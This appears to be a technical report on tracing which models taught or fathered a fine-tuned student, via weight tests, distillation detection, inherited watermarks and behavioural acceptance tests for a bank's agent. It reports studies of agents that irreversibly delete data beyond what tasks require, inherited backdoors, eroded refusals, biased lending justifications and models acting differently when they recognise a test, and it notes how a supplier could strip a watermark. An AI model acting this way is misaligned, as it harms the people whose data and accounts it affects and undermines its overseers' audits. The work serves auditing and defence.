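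In families of image classifiers, true parents typically scored 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents 0.54 to 0.57, great-grandparents 0.39 to 0.45 and unrelated models below 0.2. For language models based on Llama 3.1, the method recognised 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. For a Qwen2.5 family, it recognised 99% and wrongly accepted 1%.

The five tests for copied weights need quite different materials.

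| Test | From the student | From the suspected parent | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | Answers | Suitable control models |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities, or answers from which to estimate them | Training data in their original order | An unrelated model, to save queries |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | Weights | Nothing further |
| Thakur and Khoury | Weights | Weights | The same depth and width, and unrelated models of that design |
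| Shang and colleagues | Weights | Weights and starting weights | Known families on which to train the comparison |

The tests on weights are the obvious choice for the bank. They would quickly reveal that a supplier had used a different base model from the one it declared, but they would not reveal a second round of fine-tuning on the declared model, since the result would still be descended from it.

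### Naming a distilled student's teacher

Distillation copies no weights, so most of these tests, by design, don't detect it. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random weights. In Thakur and Khoury's trial, distilled students scored about 0.002, no higher than unrelated models. If the teacher and student share a base model, the tests will report that they are related whether or not one taught the other.

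Shang and colleagues studied thefts in which the thief distils a stolen image classifier into a network of a different design. Their examiner distils the result back into the original design and then applies the usual test. The method caught 76% of cases when the thief's student network was fairly accurate and 36% when it was poor, compared with 99% without distillation.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for the teacher's influence in the student's predictions. A student trained on a teacher's answers should find that teacher's writing less surprising than before. The examiner collects answers from several candidate teachers and measures how well the student predicts them. The measure is the loss, the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for better predictions. The examiner then measures the loss of a reference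 model, an earlier version of the student, on the same text. Each candidate's score is the improvement,

$$\text{score} = \text{loss of the reference model} - \text{loss of the student}.$$

The following losses are invented:

| Text written by | Reference model's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.45 | 1.10 | 0.35 |
| Teacher B | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| Teacher C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

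Teacher A ranks first, 0.23 ahead of teacher B. An examiner who looked only at the student's own losses would have picked teacher C, only because its writing is easy to predict. Rawat and colleagues found this mistake is common. Without a reference model, the same measure identified none of the students taught by Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B.

The controlled tests used students made by fine-tuning four small models on three different teachers' answers to mathematics and reasoning problems, with about 1,000 answers per student. The tests covered the 19 students that had improved and included a fourth candidate teacher that had taught none of them. The method identified the right teacher for all 19, even though the test problems differed from those in the training data. In one student, the signal appeared after only 32 training examples. The bank's student was trained on 363 records, more than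 enough by that standard, though records of routine office work may carry a weaker signal than long mathematical reasoning.

The method also identified the right teacher from ten candidates for each of seven public models, all trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Rawat and colleagues used only the final answers, the method failed on all seven. This is a serious limitation because many closed models show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning.

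The method can also pick the wrong teacher if the reference model is unsuitable. When the students were built on a Llama model that could already follow instructions and the reference model lacked that ability, the method was wrong every time the true teacher was GPT-OSS-120B. When a special prompt had changed the teacher's style, the method found the right teacher for only half the students. Showing each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers to imitate raised this to three quarters.

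### Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher

The examiner in these tests knew that one of the candidates was the teacher. The bank would not know that, and one candidate always ranks first even if none is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore accuse a candidate only if it ranks first on two sets of problems and its margin is clearly above a threshold on both.

The threshold was hard to set. The 76 test cases drew on the 19 students and both sets of problems, and half of them included the true teacher among the candidates. The best single threshold, 0.067, gave the right verdict in 85.5% of these cases. The same threshold was right in only 53.6% of 28 similar cases from the seven public models, barely better than chance. Setting the threshold on six of the public models and testing it on the seventh raised accuracy to 92.9%, though all seven had the same teacher.

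The size of the margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student. Students of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B, which write out long reasoning, showed large margins. The test detected only one of the seven students taught by a Llama model that doesn't write out long reasoning. It made no false accusations when the examiner had other students of the same teacher for setting the threshold. Without them, and with the true teacher missing from the list, the test accused an innocent candidate for 5 of the 19 students. An examiner who doesn't know the teacher is in this position. The bank could reasonably treat a large margin as a reason to question the supplier, but it could not use a small one to clear anybody.

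Rawat and colleagues tested only student models that had a single teacher and were trained on its written answers in the last stage of training. They did not test on-policy distillation. It is also unclear which model the method would identify as the teacher if one model had written the answers and another had rewritten them.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three public models whose teachers are unknown. They call this a preliminary exploration that cannot support definite conclusions.

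The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, with an earlier preview version as the reference model. DeepSeek-R1 came first by a wide margin on both sets of problems. The dates also fit, since the preview appeared in November 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and the final QwQ in March 2025. Alibaba may have used DeepSeek-R1's outputs between the two QwQ releases.

For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview scored highest, but the reference model was a much smaller and older DeepSeek model. A second clue pointed to o1, which uses unusual typographical characters more often than other models. Rawat and colleagues gave each model o1's answers with these characters either intact or replaced by plain codes, and measured how much the replacement worsened its predictions, again relative to a reference model. The difference was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students they had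 trained on o1's answers, at most 0.037 for models that had probably never learned from o1, and 0.937 for DeepSeek-R1. They regard this as a cue that is not sufficient evidence on its own. OpenAI, which has publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, helped fund the research, and one of the researchers works there.

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models had no suitable earlier version to use as the reference model. With the very old GPT-2 XL as the reference instead, DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers. But if all three learned from o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ would resemble GPT-OSS without having taught it. The method cannot determine which model taught which when they may all have learned from one another.

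### Training comparison models

Chen and Du's short study *Poster* (October 2026) replaces the borrowed threshold with one tailored to the case. The examiner picks a single suspected teacher and trains two groups of shadow models to imitate the suspect model's two possible histories. One group learns from the teacher's written reasoning, the other from reference answers that the teacher had no part in. The examiner then checks which group the suspect model resembles.

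Any one question gives only weak evidence. For example, the taught shadows might predict the teacher's reasoning on some question with an average log-probability of −0.9 and the untaught ones with −1.0, with each group varying by about 0.1. A suspect that scores −0.92 would be closer to the taught group, but this would multiply the odds that it was taught by only about 1.35. In the actual experiment, single questions separated taught from untaught models little better than chance, but adding up the evidence from all 500 questions separated them perfectly.

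With $M$ untaught shadows, of which $k$ score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{M+1}.$$

Chen and Du trained 50 shadow models of each kind, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/51, or just under 0.02. At a threshold of 0.02, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent ones. At a looser threshold of 0.05, it also flagged suspects trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, although their scores fell between those of the two groups.

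Unlike the method of Rawat and colleagues, this test controls false accusations, but the examiner has to train a hundred models, which is practical for a student like the bank's but perhaps not for a large one. The test assumes that the shadows went through the same kind of training as the suspect, and that the suspect learned from the very questions in the test. The second assumption normally requires the teacher's developer to have found the supplier's queries in its own logs. Both assumptions held in the main experiment, which paired a Qwen teacher with suspects built on a Llama model. When Chen and Du tried a teacher and a suspect that both came from the Qwen family, the two groups were even further apart. The bank could use such a test to confirm a suspicion about a particular teacher, with the help of that teacher's developer, but not to search for a teacher that nobody had thought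 of.

### Finding the descendants of a flawed model

Much of this research grew out of disputes over licences and intellectual property, but lineage also matters for safety. If an audit uncovers a backdoor or another fault in a widely used base model, every model built on it may have inherited the fault. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that an organisation could then test all its models against the faulty one and withdraw, retrain or strengthen the descendants. This takes fewer queries than separate investigations, because the answers from the faulty model and the controls can be reused in every comparison. Signed histories would allow the same search, but only among models that have them.

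Even small error rates matter in a large search. Suppose a hub holds 10,000 models, and 200 of them descend from the faulty one. At the rates Shang and colleagues report for Llama 3.1, a search would find 194 of the descendants and flag 196 unrelated models, so about half the alarms would be false. A second test on the weights could remove most of the false alarms. The six descendants that the first test missed would stay in use, and might well include the ones whose makers had tried to hide their origin.

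Descent from a faulty model is a reason to examine a student, but later training may have weakened or removed the fault. If OpenAI's goblin habit had been dangerous and the affected models' weights had been public, weight tests could have found fine-tuned copies of those models. Students that other companies had trained on the models' answers would have been much harder to find, particularly if the companies had seen only the final answers and not the reasoning. Tracing these students reliably would require a stronger signal than teachers leave by accident. A developer can plant such a signal in its model's outputs before others train on them.

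## Marking a teacher's outputs so that students carry the mark

A teacher's natural style is hard to use as evidence that a student trained on its outputs, because nobody knows in advance how closely a student trained on other text will resemble it. A developer can avoid this problem by adding a random pattern that depends on a secret key to the teacher's outputs. A student that never trained on those outputs can match the pattern only by chance, and anyone with the key can calculate the odds. The developer can also mark every answer, so it doesn't have to guess which customers will use the answers to train students.

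Some developers already mark their models' text for a different purpose, to help people recognise it as AI-written. EU law now requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and the AI company Anthropic began watermarking the text of its Claude models in August 2026. A student trained on watermarked text can also pick up the watermark.

### How a keyed watermark works

In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) build on a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. It works as follows.

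1. Before the teacher writes a token, its software combines a secret key with the last few tokens, for example the last two. The result seeds a random number generator.
2. The generator selects a fixed share of the vocabulary, here half, as favoured tokens. Different preceding tokens would lead to an unrelated selection.
3. The software multiplies the probability of every favoured token by the same factor and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The teacher then picks a token as usual.
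4. A detector that has the key repeats steps 1 and 2 for each position in a text and counts the favoured tokens.

The watermark builds up where several words could plausibly come next. Suppose the teacher has written "The weather today was cold and", and "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely to follow. If the watermark favours only "grey", by a factor of 7, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 87.5%. After "2 + 2 =", the teacher might give "4" a probability of 99.9%. Even if the watermark favours every alternative to "4", the probability of "4" only falls to 99.3%.

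Now suppose that the detector finds 560 favoured tokens among 1,000, where chance would give about 500. With $n$ for the number of tokens, $g$ for the observed share and $\gamma$ for the expected share, Xu and colleagues calculate a p-value of

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2} = e^{-2 \times 1000 \times 0.06^2} \approx 0.00075.$$

Unmarked text would produce such a count less than once in 1,300 attempts. The formula is cautious. Treating the tokens as tosses of a fair coin gives a probability of about 0.00008. The p-value also depends heavily on the text's length. If 56 tokens out of 100 were favoured, the share would be the same but the p-value would be 0.49, which is no evidence of a mark.

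Raising the probability of favoured tokens distorts the text slightly. Claude's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, avoids this by changing only the source of randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as random as before, but someone who knows pi could later trace them to it. Likewise, "overcast" and "grey" each appear as often as they would without the watermark, but the key and the preceding words determine which one appears where. Anthropic reports no effect on quality in its internal tests. Google DeepMind found no significant difference in users' ratings when it watermarked part of the traffic to its Gemini models.

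### How a student inherits the watermark

If the teacher usually wrote "grey" after "was cold and", a student trained on its text will tend to do so too, although it never had the key. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that an examiner can detect this. The term "radioactive" comes from earlier work on images, in which marked training data left a measurable trace in models trained on it. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) adds that the more closely a model fits the marked text, the more of the bias it memorises.

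The student's bias is faint and shows only after token sequences that appeared in its marked training text, because each sequence of preceding tokens has its own list of favoured tokens. Sander and colleagues found that running the ordinary detector on a student's answers reveals very little. When they had the student's weights, they instead fed the student passages written by the teacher, recorded its most likely next token at each position, and counted how many of those tokens were favoured.

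Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned another Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. When only 5% of the training text was marked, the p-value was below $10^{-5}$, even when the examiner had none of the training text and had to generate similar passages. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that covers these experiments, reports that at least 10% of the text had to be marked when the examiner could see only the student's answers. When all the training data was marked, training a small adapter on a compressed model left a weaker trace than training all the weights (p-values of $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-32}$, respectively), but the weaker trace was still clear.

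A faint bias takes a lot of text to detect. If 51% of a student's predictions are favoured, the formula above gives a p-value of 0.82 for 1,000 tokens and about 0.000000002 for 100,000. At that scale, repetition becomes a problem. If "in order" is followed by "to" 500 times in the test, and the key happens to favour "to" there, an innocent student would score 500 favoured tokens from one coincidence. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once. *TextSeal* (2026), which uses a similar test, notes that a student may also copy a marked phrase from earlier in the passage, so the examiner should skip positions where the phrase has already occurred.

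### Choosing tokens that a student will learn

The four-step scheme above gives every favoured token the same boost, including tokens that hardly fit the sentence. Those tokens make the text worse, and a student learns little from them. Xu and colleagues instead choose tokens for their expected effect on a future student. They don't know which student that will be, so they use another small model as a proxy.

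Write $q_t$ for the probability that the proxy gives to token $t$, and $L$ for the total probability it gives to all favoured tokens. The teacher's preference for each token changes in proportion to

$$\Delta_t = \begin{cases} q_t(1-L) & \text{if } t \text{ is favoured,}\\ -q_t L & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This approximates how much one training step on the token would raise the proxy's total probability for favoured tokens. For example, the proxy might give 50% to "grey" and 1% to its obscure synonym "nubilous", which are both favoured, and 49% to "overcast", which is not. Then $L$ is 0.51, and the changes are about +0.245 for "grey", +0.005 for "nubilous" and −0.250 for "overcast". The older scheme would promote "nubilous" as strongly as "grey".

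Xu and colleagues tested both schemes on school mathematics problems. In the hardest test, the student came from a different model family from the proxy, and the examiner saw neither the student's weights nor its training data. With a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging any of the 100 unmarked students, the new method detected 55% of the marked students and the older one detected 24%.

However, at the strength of mark used in that comparison, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% when the mark was weaker. Few companies would accept such a loss for ordinary customers, and Xu and colleagues expect developers to mark only the responses to requests that look like an attempt to copy the model. The bank's supplier collected 400 records of routine office work, which probably would not look like such an attempt.

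### Detecting students from their answers

Counting tokens works poorly when the watermark depends on a longer run of preceding tokens, because the same run rarely occurs twice. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the watermark's effect on training. They found that training on marked text shifts a model's weights in two directions, one that reflects the task and a much weaker one that depends on the key. An examiner without access to the student's weights can estimate the key-dependent direction from the student's answers.

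1. The teacher's developer has the teacher answer 512 prompts under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
2. For each set of answers, the developer calculates how training on them would shift the weights of a small probe model. It does the same for the suspect's answers to other prompts.
3. It removes from every shift the directions that also appear when unmarked models answer. These reflect mathematics or ordinary English, whatever the key.
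4. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining shifts match the suspect's. If the real key comes first, the p-value is 1/1,000.

For each number of preceding tokens used by the watermark, Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students across 24 model architectures on a marked teacher's mathematical reasoning. They set the detection threshold for an intended false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, their method detected 79% of the students, compared with 29% for the token-counting method of Sander and colleagues. With three preceding tokens, it detected 45%, compared with 1.3%. Most of the students it missed had failed to learn the mathematics, so they would have been of little use to anyone copying the teacher.

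The test conditions were favourable in other ways. With three preceding tokens and a looser threshold of one false accusation in 100, detection fell to chance when 10% or less of the training data was marked. Detection also fell from 100% to 16% when the students trained much smaller adapters. It depended on the subject of the questions too, so a negative result applies only to the subject tested. Students trained on competition mathematics were detected in 83% of cases on similar problems, but in only 10% on school mathematics and 4% on programming.

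The method also needs about 450 hours of processor time to prepare the 1,000 keys, though testing each suspect model then takes less than two hours. More seriously, the promised rate of false accusations is an average over all possible keys, while a developer may use one key for years. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of innocent models, the typical key flagged 4.3%, but the worst of the 1,000 flagged about 25%. Part of that spread is chance, because in a test of that size the worst key would have flagged about 13.5% even if every key had the intended error rate. Still, a developer would be wise to test its key on many unmarked models before accusing anybody.

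### Marking scores instead of text

A watermark in the teacher's text cannot reach a student that trains only on its own answers. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the mark in the teacher's scores instead. In the training they studied, the teacher gives each of the student's answers a single score rather than one score per token.

The teacher's developer first registers a secret list of harmless preferences, such as solving a programming problem from the bottom up rather than top down. If an answer is good enough and takes the preferred approach, its score rises by 5% of the scale. If it takes the opposite approach, its score falls by the same amount. On a scale of 0 to 100, an answer worth 80 would get 85 or 75. Two answers can swap ranks only if their original scores were within 10 points of each other, which limits the damage to training. OpenAI's goblin habit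 arose in much the same way, but unintentionally.

To test a student, the developer counts how often its correct answers follow the registered preferences and compares the result with the same count for models that never received the scores. At a 1% threshold, the test detected all eight marked students and flagged none of 40 unmarked ones. That is encouraging, but with only 40 unmarked students tested, the true false-positive rate could still be around 7%.

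### Marks that several contributors add to the weights

Several developers may fine-tune a model in turn. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) lets each of them leave a mark in the weights. A developer's private key selects groups of weights and assigns each weight a plus or minus sign. Each group encodes one bit, which is 1 if the signed sum of its weights is positive and 0 if it is negative. For example, if a group contains the weights 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4 with the signs plus, plus and minus, the sum is −0.3 and the bit is 0. To store a 1 instead, the developer nudges each weight in the direction of its sign until the sum is safely above zero. Real groups are much larger, so each weight moves very little, and later changes to some of the weights rarely flip the bit.

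In the main experiments, four contributors marked a model in turn, with a round of fine-tuning between marks. Zhang and colleagues recovered every bit of all four marks, and in a separate test recovered all the marks of 12 contributors. To recover its mark, each contributor needed only the finished model and its own key, whereas the weight comparisons in the previous section also require the suspected parent.

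A mark has 32 bits, and the test accepts a claim if at least 24 of them match. In 200 trials with wrong keys, it accepted one false claim, while an earlier method accepted 176. One false acceptance is about what we would expect by chance, since 32 coin tosses give 24 or more heads about once in 285 attempts. Requiring 29 matches would reduce the chance of a false acceptance to about one in 800,000. All the genuine marks would still have passed after ordinary fine-tuning, and also after Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits each.

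The models were small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the marks don't show the order in which the contributors worked. Distillation copies no weights, so LineageMark could show the bank who had worked on the base model but not who had taught the student.

### What a match would tell the bank

Suppose a test finds Claude's watermark in the bank's student. The supplier may have trained it on Claude's answers, but there are more innocent explanations. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that people often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarise text that came from elsewhere, so the supplier might have used Claude only to tidy up another teacher's records. Sander and colleagues point out that people hired to write training data sometimes have a chatbot do the work. If that happened here, the supplier may not know that the data contains Claude's text.

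The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of developers whose marks are tested. If the bank tested an innocent student for the marks of 20 developers, each at a 1% threshold, the chance of at least one false match would be about 18%. Anyone who stole a developer's key could also fake evidence by having another model write text with that developer's mark.

Failing to detect a teacher is at least as likely. If a supplier uses several teachers, each mark covers only part of the data, and a second teacher that supplies a small share of the answers may leave too little to detect. Further training can also weaken a mark. Code and factual statements may carry little of the mark to begin with, because they leave little choice of wording. The records used to train the bank's student consist largely of commands, file listings and reports, so they would have left much less room for a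 watermark than the mathematical reasoning that Chang and colleagues used.

A mark identifies a teacher but doesn't show whether that teacher is safe. The teacher that Dang and colleagues trained to delete things could have carried a perfect watermark. Anthropic's watermark indicates only that Claude was probably involved. It doesn't reveal the system prompt, which can be the source of a trait, as it was in the main owl experiment.

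### A mark that recipients could check themselves

At present, the bank would probably have to ask someone else to look for a watermark. Anthropic offers a free tool for checking the signed labels it attaches to files, but restricts its text-watermark detector to organisations such as regulators, researchers and news media, and to some companies that must check their own Claude outputs. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content requires signatories to provide detection tools, in principle free of charge, but according to the law firm PLMJ, it restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists.

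The key must stay secret because, unlike a signature on a file, this kind of watermark uses the same key for marking and checking, so anyone who has the key to check it can also forge it. Even without the key, a supplier with unlimited access to a detector could keep altering its student until the mark disappeared. Researchers have proposed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key, but a student inherits only a faint statistical bias, which may not be enough to reproduce a signature hidden in its teacher's text.

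If the supplier hands over the training records, the bank's simplest option is to have the teacher's developer check them directly. The watermark is much stronger in those records than in a student. Testing the student would still be useful for finding teachers whose records the supplier had withheld. The developer could send the bank some marked passages, and the bank could run the student on them and return only the predicted tokens. The developer would then count the tokens that the watermark favours and report a p-value. This test would not require sharing the student's weights or the developer's key.

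The bank would also need a reason to trust the developer's answer. A developer wanting to accuse a competitor's student could try 1,000 keys and report the one that gave the most suspicious count. To rule this out, developers could publish a dated digest of each key before anyone trains a student on the marked text. An independent laboratory could hold a copy of the key and repeat the count.

The bank could not reasonably approach every developer, so it would need a shared service that checked many marks at once. The law firm Freshfields reports that the EU code includes options for checking content without running each provider's detector in turn. Those options apply to texts and files. A service that checked student models would have to apply the stricter statistics described above.

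Even such a service would miss many open-weight teachers. Most text watermarks depend on the software that picks the tokens, and anyone who downloads a model can run it with different software. *How To Catch a Distilled Model* describes an attempt to train a hidden signature into the teacher's weights instead. In a test with one small teacher and one smaller student, the signature was clear when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, but it fell short of the researchers' threshold when the student trained on text. Until such methods improve, the bank cannot treat a missing mark as evidence that its student had no undeclared teacher.

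## Testing the finished student

Even if the bank still doesn't know which model taught its student, it can test the student's behaviour on a copy of its own systems. An agent that deletes accounts does the same damage whichever model it learned from, and the test doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty or record-keeping.

Tests also catch faults that no teacher caused. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four open models on ordinary material such as mathematics, code and legal text, and measured how often each model refused harmful requests before and after. The refusal rate fell in 15 of 16 cases. One small Llama model refused 78% of the requests before training on code and 14% afterwards.

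### A student that deletes too readily

Dang and colleagues' experiment, which is behind the bank's case, is also a good template for an acceptance test. The deleting teacher and its student started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the student trained only on the filtered records of harmless work.

Dang and colleagues tested the student on 100 tasks from ten areas, including user accounts, log files, cloud servers and customer support. Each task left room for judgement and did not tell the student to delete anything. The student could choose among four destructive tools and ten milder ones, such as archiving a file, suspending an account or flagging it for review. The researchers recorded only whether the student's first substantive action was destructive, so looking things up first did not count against it.

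They repeated the training with three random seeds and ran each student through the tasks five times, which gave 1,500 trials. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untouched base model. In a second test, the tools actually ran, and the student could issue up to eight commands, one at a time, and see the result of each. It irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the base model.

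The teacher's habit explains only part of the gap between student and base. The biased teachers wrote terse plans of about 9 to 14 words, usually with a single tool call, while the base model wrote about 65 words and three or four calls. A student that trains on terse plans learns to act at once, and some of its first actions will be destructive. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but swapped every destructive tool for a reversible one. They call its student the format-matched control. They also trained a control student whose teacher had learned unrelated harmless tasks.

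| Model | Destructive first action, tools not running | Destructive first action, tools running | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched base | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher with unrelated tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The teacher's tendency to delete explains only part of the rise, because the control students, who had harmless teachers, also chose destruction more often when they had to commit to a plan immediately. Most of that increase disappeared when they could investigate first. The deleting teacher's student remained 20 points above the format-matched control, and Dang and colleagues treat this difference as the inherited trait.

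The students also varied widely around the 35.5% average. Three runs of the same recipe with different seeds gave rates of 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%. A supplier that tested one student and shipped another from a new training run could therefore be badly wrong about the one it shipped, even if it acted in good faith.

Dang and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. Students with 14 billion parameters chose destruction first in 33.1% of trials, against 3.8% for their base model, and students with 32 billion did so in 22.8%, against 6.6%. The evidence across model families is weaker. When a Llama teacher taught a Qwen student, the rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, but one of the three students had a rate of only 3.6%.

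A stricter check of the records did not help. After the word filter, Dang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model read the remaining records and flag any that hinted at destruction. The model had recognised all five test examples that contained no filtered word, yet it found only one more record to remove. Students trained after this second check chose destruction first in 41.8% of trials. The mildest student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8% after that one record was removed, a change that reflects chance more than the record's influence.

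The number of records the word filter rejected was more informative than their contents. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the records from the biased 8-billion-parameter teachers, but at most three of 400 from either control teacher. Those counts would have given a recipient good reason to ask about the teacher. They are not a dependable warning, however, because the filter kept most of the larger teachers' records and the habit still passed to their students.

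The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. On 20 tasks that ruled out destructive actions, for example because an account was under a legal hold, they acted destructively in 0 to 3% of trials in every configuration but one, where the rate was 14.1%. They also did about as well as the base model on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. A recipient who checked only general ability and obedience to clear rules would probably have accepted them.

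### An acceptance procedure

Dang and colleagues conclude that auditors should test both teacher and student on ambiguous scenarios. For the bank, this could become the following procedure.

1. Test the exact file that will run, with the same compression, system prompt and tools.
2. Write tasks from the bank's own work and keep them from the supplier, who could otherwise train the student to pass. Most should be ambiguous. Some should forbid deletion, and some should require it, so that an agent that never deletes anything also fails.
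3. Run the same tasks on the untouched base model and on the teacher. The teacher needs the system prompt that it had when it wrote the training records.
4. Let the tools act on a disposable copy of the bank's systems, and record both the first substantive action and what is left at the end.
5. Fix the number of trials and the pass mark before looking at any results.
6. Repeat the tests for every new version, including one trained again with the same recipe.

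The first step includes compression because it can change a student's behaviour. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a subliminal preference for pandas by training it on number lists. At the usual 16 bits per weight, its probability of naming the panda as its favourite animal was about 55%, compared with 17% for control students. They then rounded the weights to 4 bits with two common methods. One raised the probability to about 64% and the other lowered it to about 29%, although the average size of the rounding errors was nearly identical. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. Students that had learned the preference from text about pandas hardly changed under either 4-bit method. The experiment covers one preference in one model, but a bank that tested the full-size file and ran a compressed copy would not know whether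 the test results applied to the copy.

The choice of tools also affects what a test can detect. When Dang and colleagues offered only one milder tool, the base model chose destruction first in 77.2% of trials and the student in 82.7%, so the test hardly distinguished them. With five milder tools, the rates were 9.2% and 49.9%. A supplier could make a biased student look ordinary by offering both models few milder tools.

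General safety tests are a poor substitute for tasks from the bank's own business. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assist with credit risk. Its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending rules, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. All the percentages fit a test with 24 prompts, in which case the original model refused only two, so the rise in biased justifications is the stronger finding.

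Writing enough good tasks takes time, but software can do part of it. Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom automates behavioural tests. In January 2026, Anthropic also made the scenarios in its Petri tool more realistic, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the student makes no unjustified deletion in 300 independent trials. If it really makes them at a rate $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

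$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The bank can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials. If the agent handled 2,000 accounts a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean up to 20 lost accounts a month. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 clean trials.

These trials have to be different tasks, drawn at random from the work that the agent will do. Running 100 tasks three times each provides less information than running 300 different tasks once, because a student that archives a file once will probably archive it again. The limit also doesn't apply to backdoors or to kinds of work that the tasks leave out.

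Requiring a run with no failures may be too strict. The untouched Llama model in Dang and colleagues' experiment chose destruction first in 1.2% of trials, and a model with that rate would have only about a 3% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. It makes more sense for the bank to decide how much worse than the base model the student may be. Strongly biased students are still easy to catch. Even the mildest of the three, at 8.8%, would have about a one in 10,000 chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, though its chance over 20 tasks would be about one in six.

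The bank must also decide how far to trust a pass or a failure, which depends on how common bad students are. Suppose 2% of the students on the market are bad, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. Among 10,000 students, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad students | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good students | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
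| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged students are bad (180 of 670), and about 0.2% of those that pass are bad (20 of 9,330). The test cuts the risk of accepting a bad student to about a ninth, but the bank shouldn't accuse a supplier because of one flag. If it ran a second, unrelated test with the same error rates on the flagged students, 87% of those flagged twice would be bad. It would also accept 18 more bad students, which the first test caught and the second missed.

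These results depend heavily on the starting figure of 2%. Dang and colleagues tried five pairings of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 12 of the 15 students of a deleting teacher turned out worse than their base. If the bank knew that its student had such a teacher and put the chance of a bad student at 80%, about 30% of the students that passed would still be bad. So the bank should test the teacher even though it can test the student directly, and a record of the teacher's name is worth having.

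### Comparing the student's activations with the base model's

A recipient that holds the weights can also look for changes inside the model. The simplest method runs the student and its base on the same prompts, averages the activations of each, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{student}} - \bar h_{\text{base}}.$$

The resulting direction $v$ summarises what fine-tuning changed. If two internal values average (0.9, 0.2) in the student and (0.1, 0.2) in the base, then $v$ is (0.8, 0), so only the first average changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses such differences, measured on unrelated text, to work out the subject of a narrow round of fine-tuning.

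Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested the approach on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, all four put code into answers that had nothing to do with programming. Syed computed $v$ from 115 prompts and used it as a probe, a simple classifier that measures how far along $v$ an activation lies and applies a threshold. The probe distinguished the fine-tuned models' activations from the base models' with 99.6% accuracy.

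A probe can respond to a change that has no effect on behaviour, so Syed added a steering check. While the model runs, the examiner subtracts a multiple of $v$ from its activations,

$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

and sees whether the bad behaviour declines. The number of answers with stray code fell from 70 to 32 out of 115 in the Qwen model and from 83 to 32 in the Llama model. Across all four models, the reduction was between 21 and 51 answers. Subtracting a random direction of the same length had almost no effect on three of the models, which suggests that $v$ really was connected to the behaviour. The result for the fourth, Google's Gemma, was borderline.

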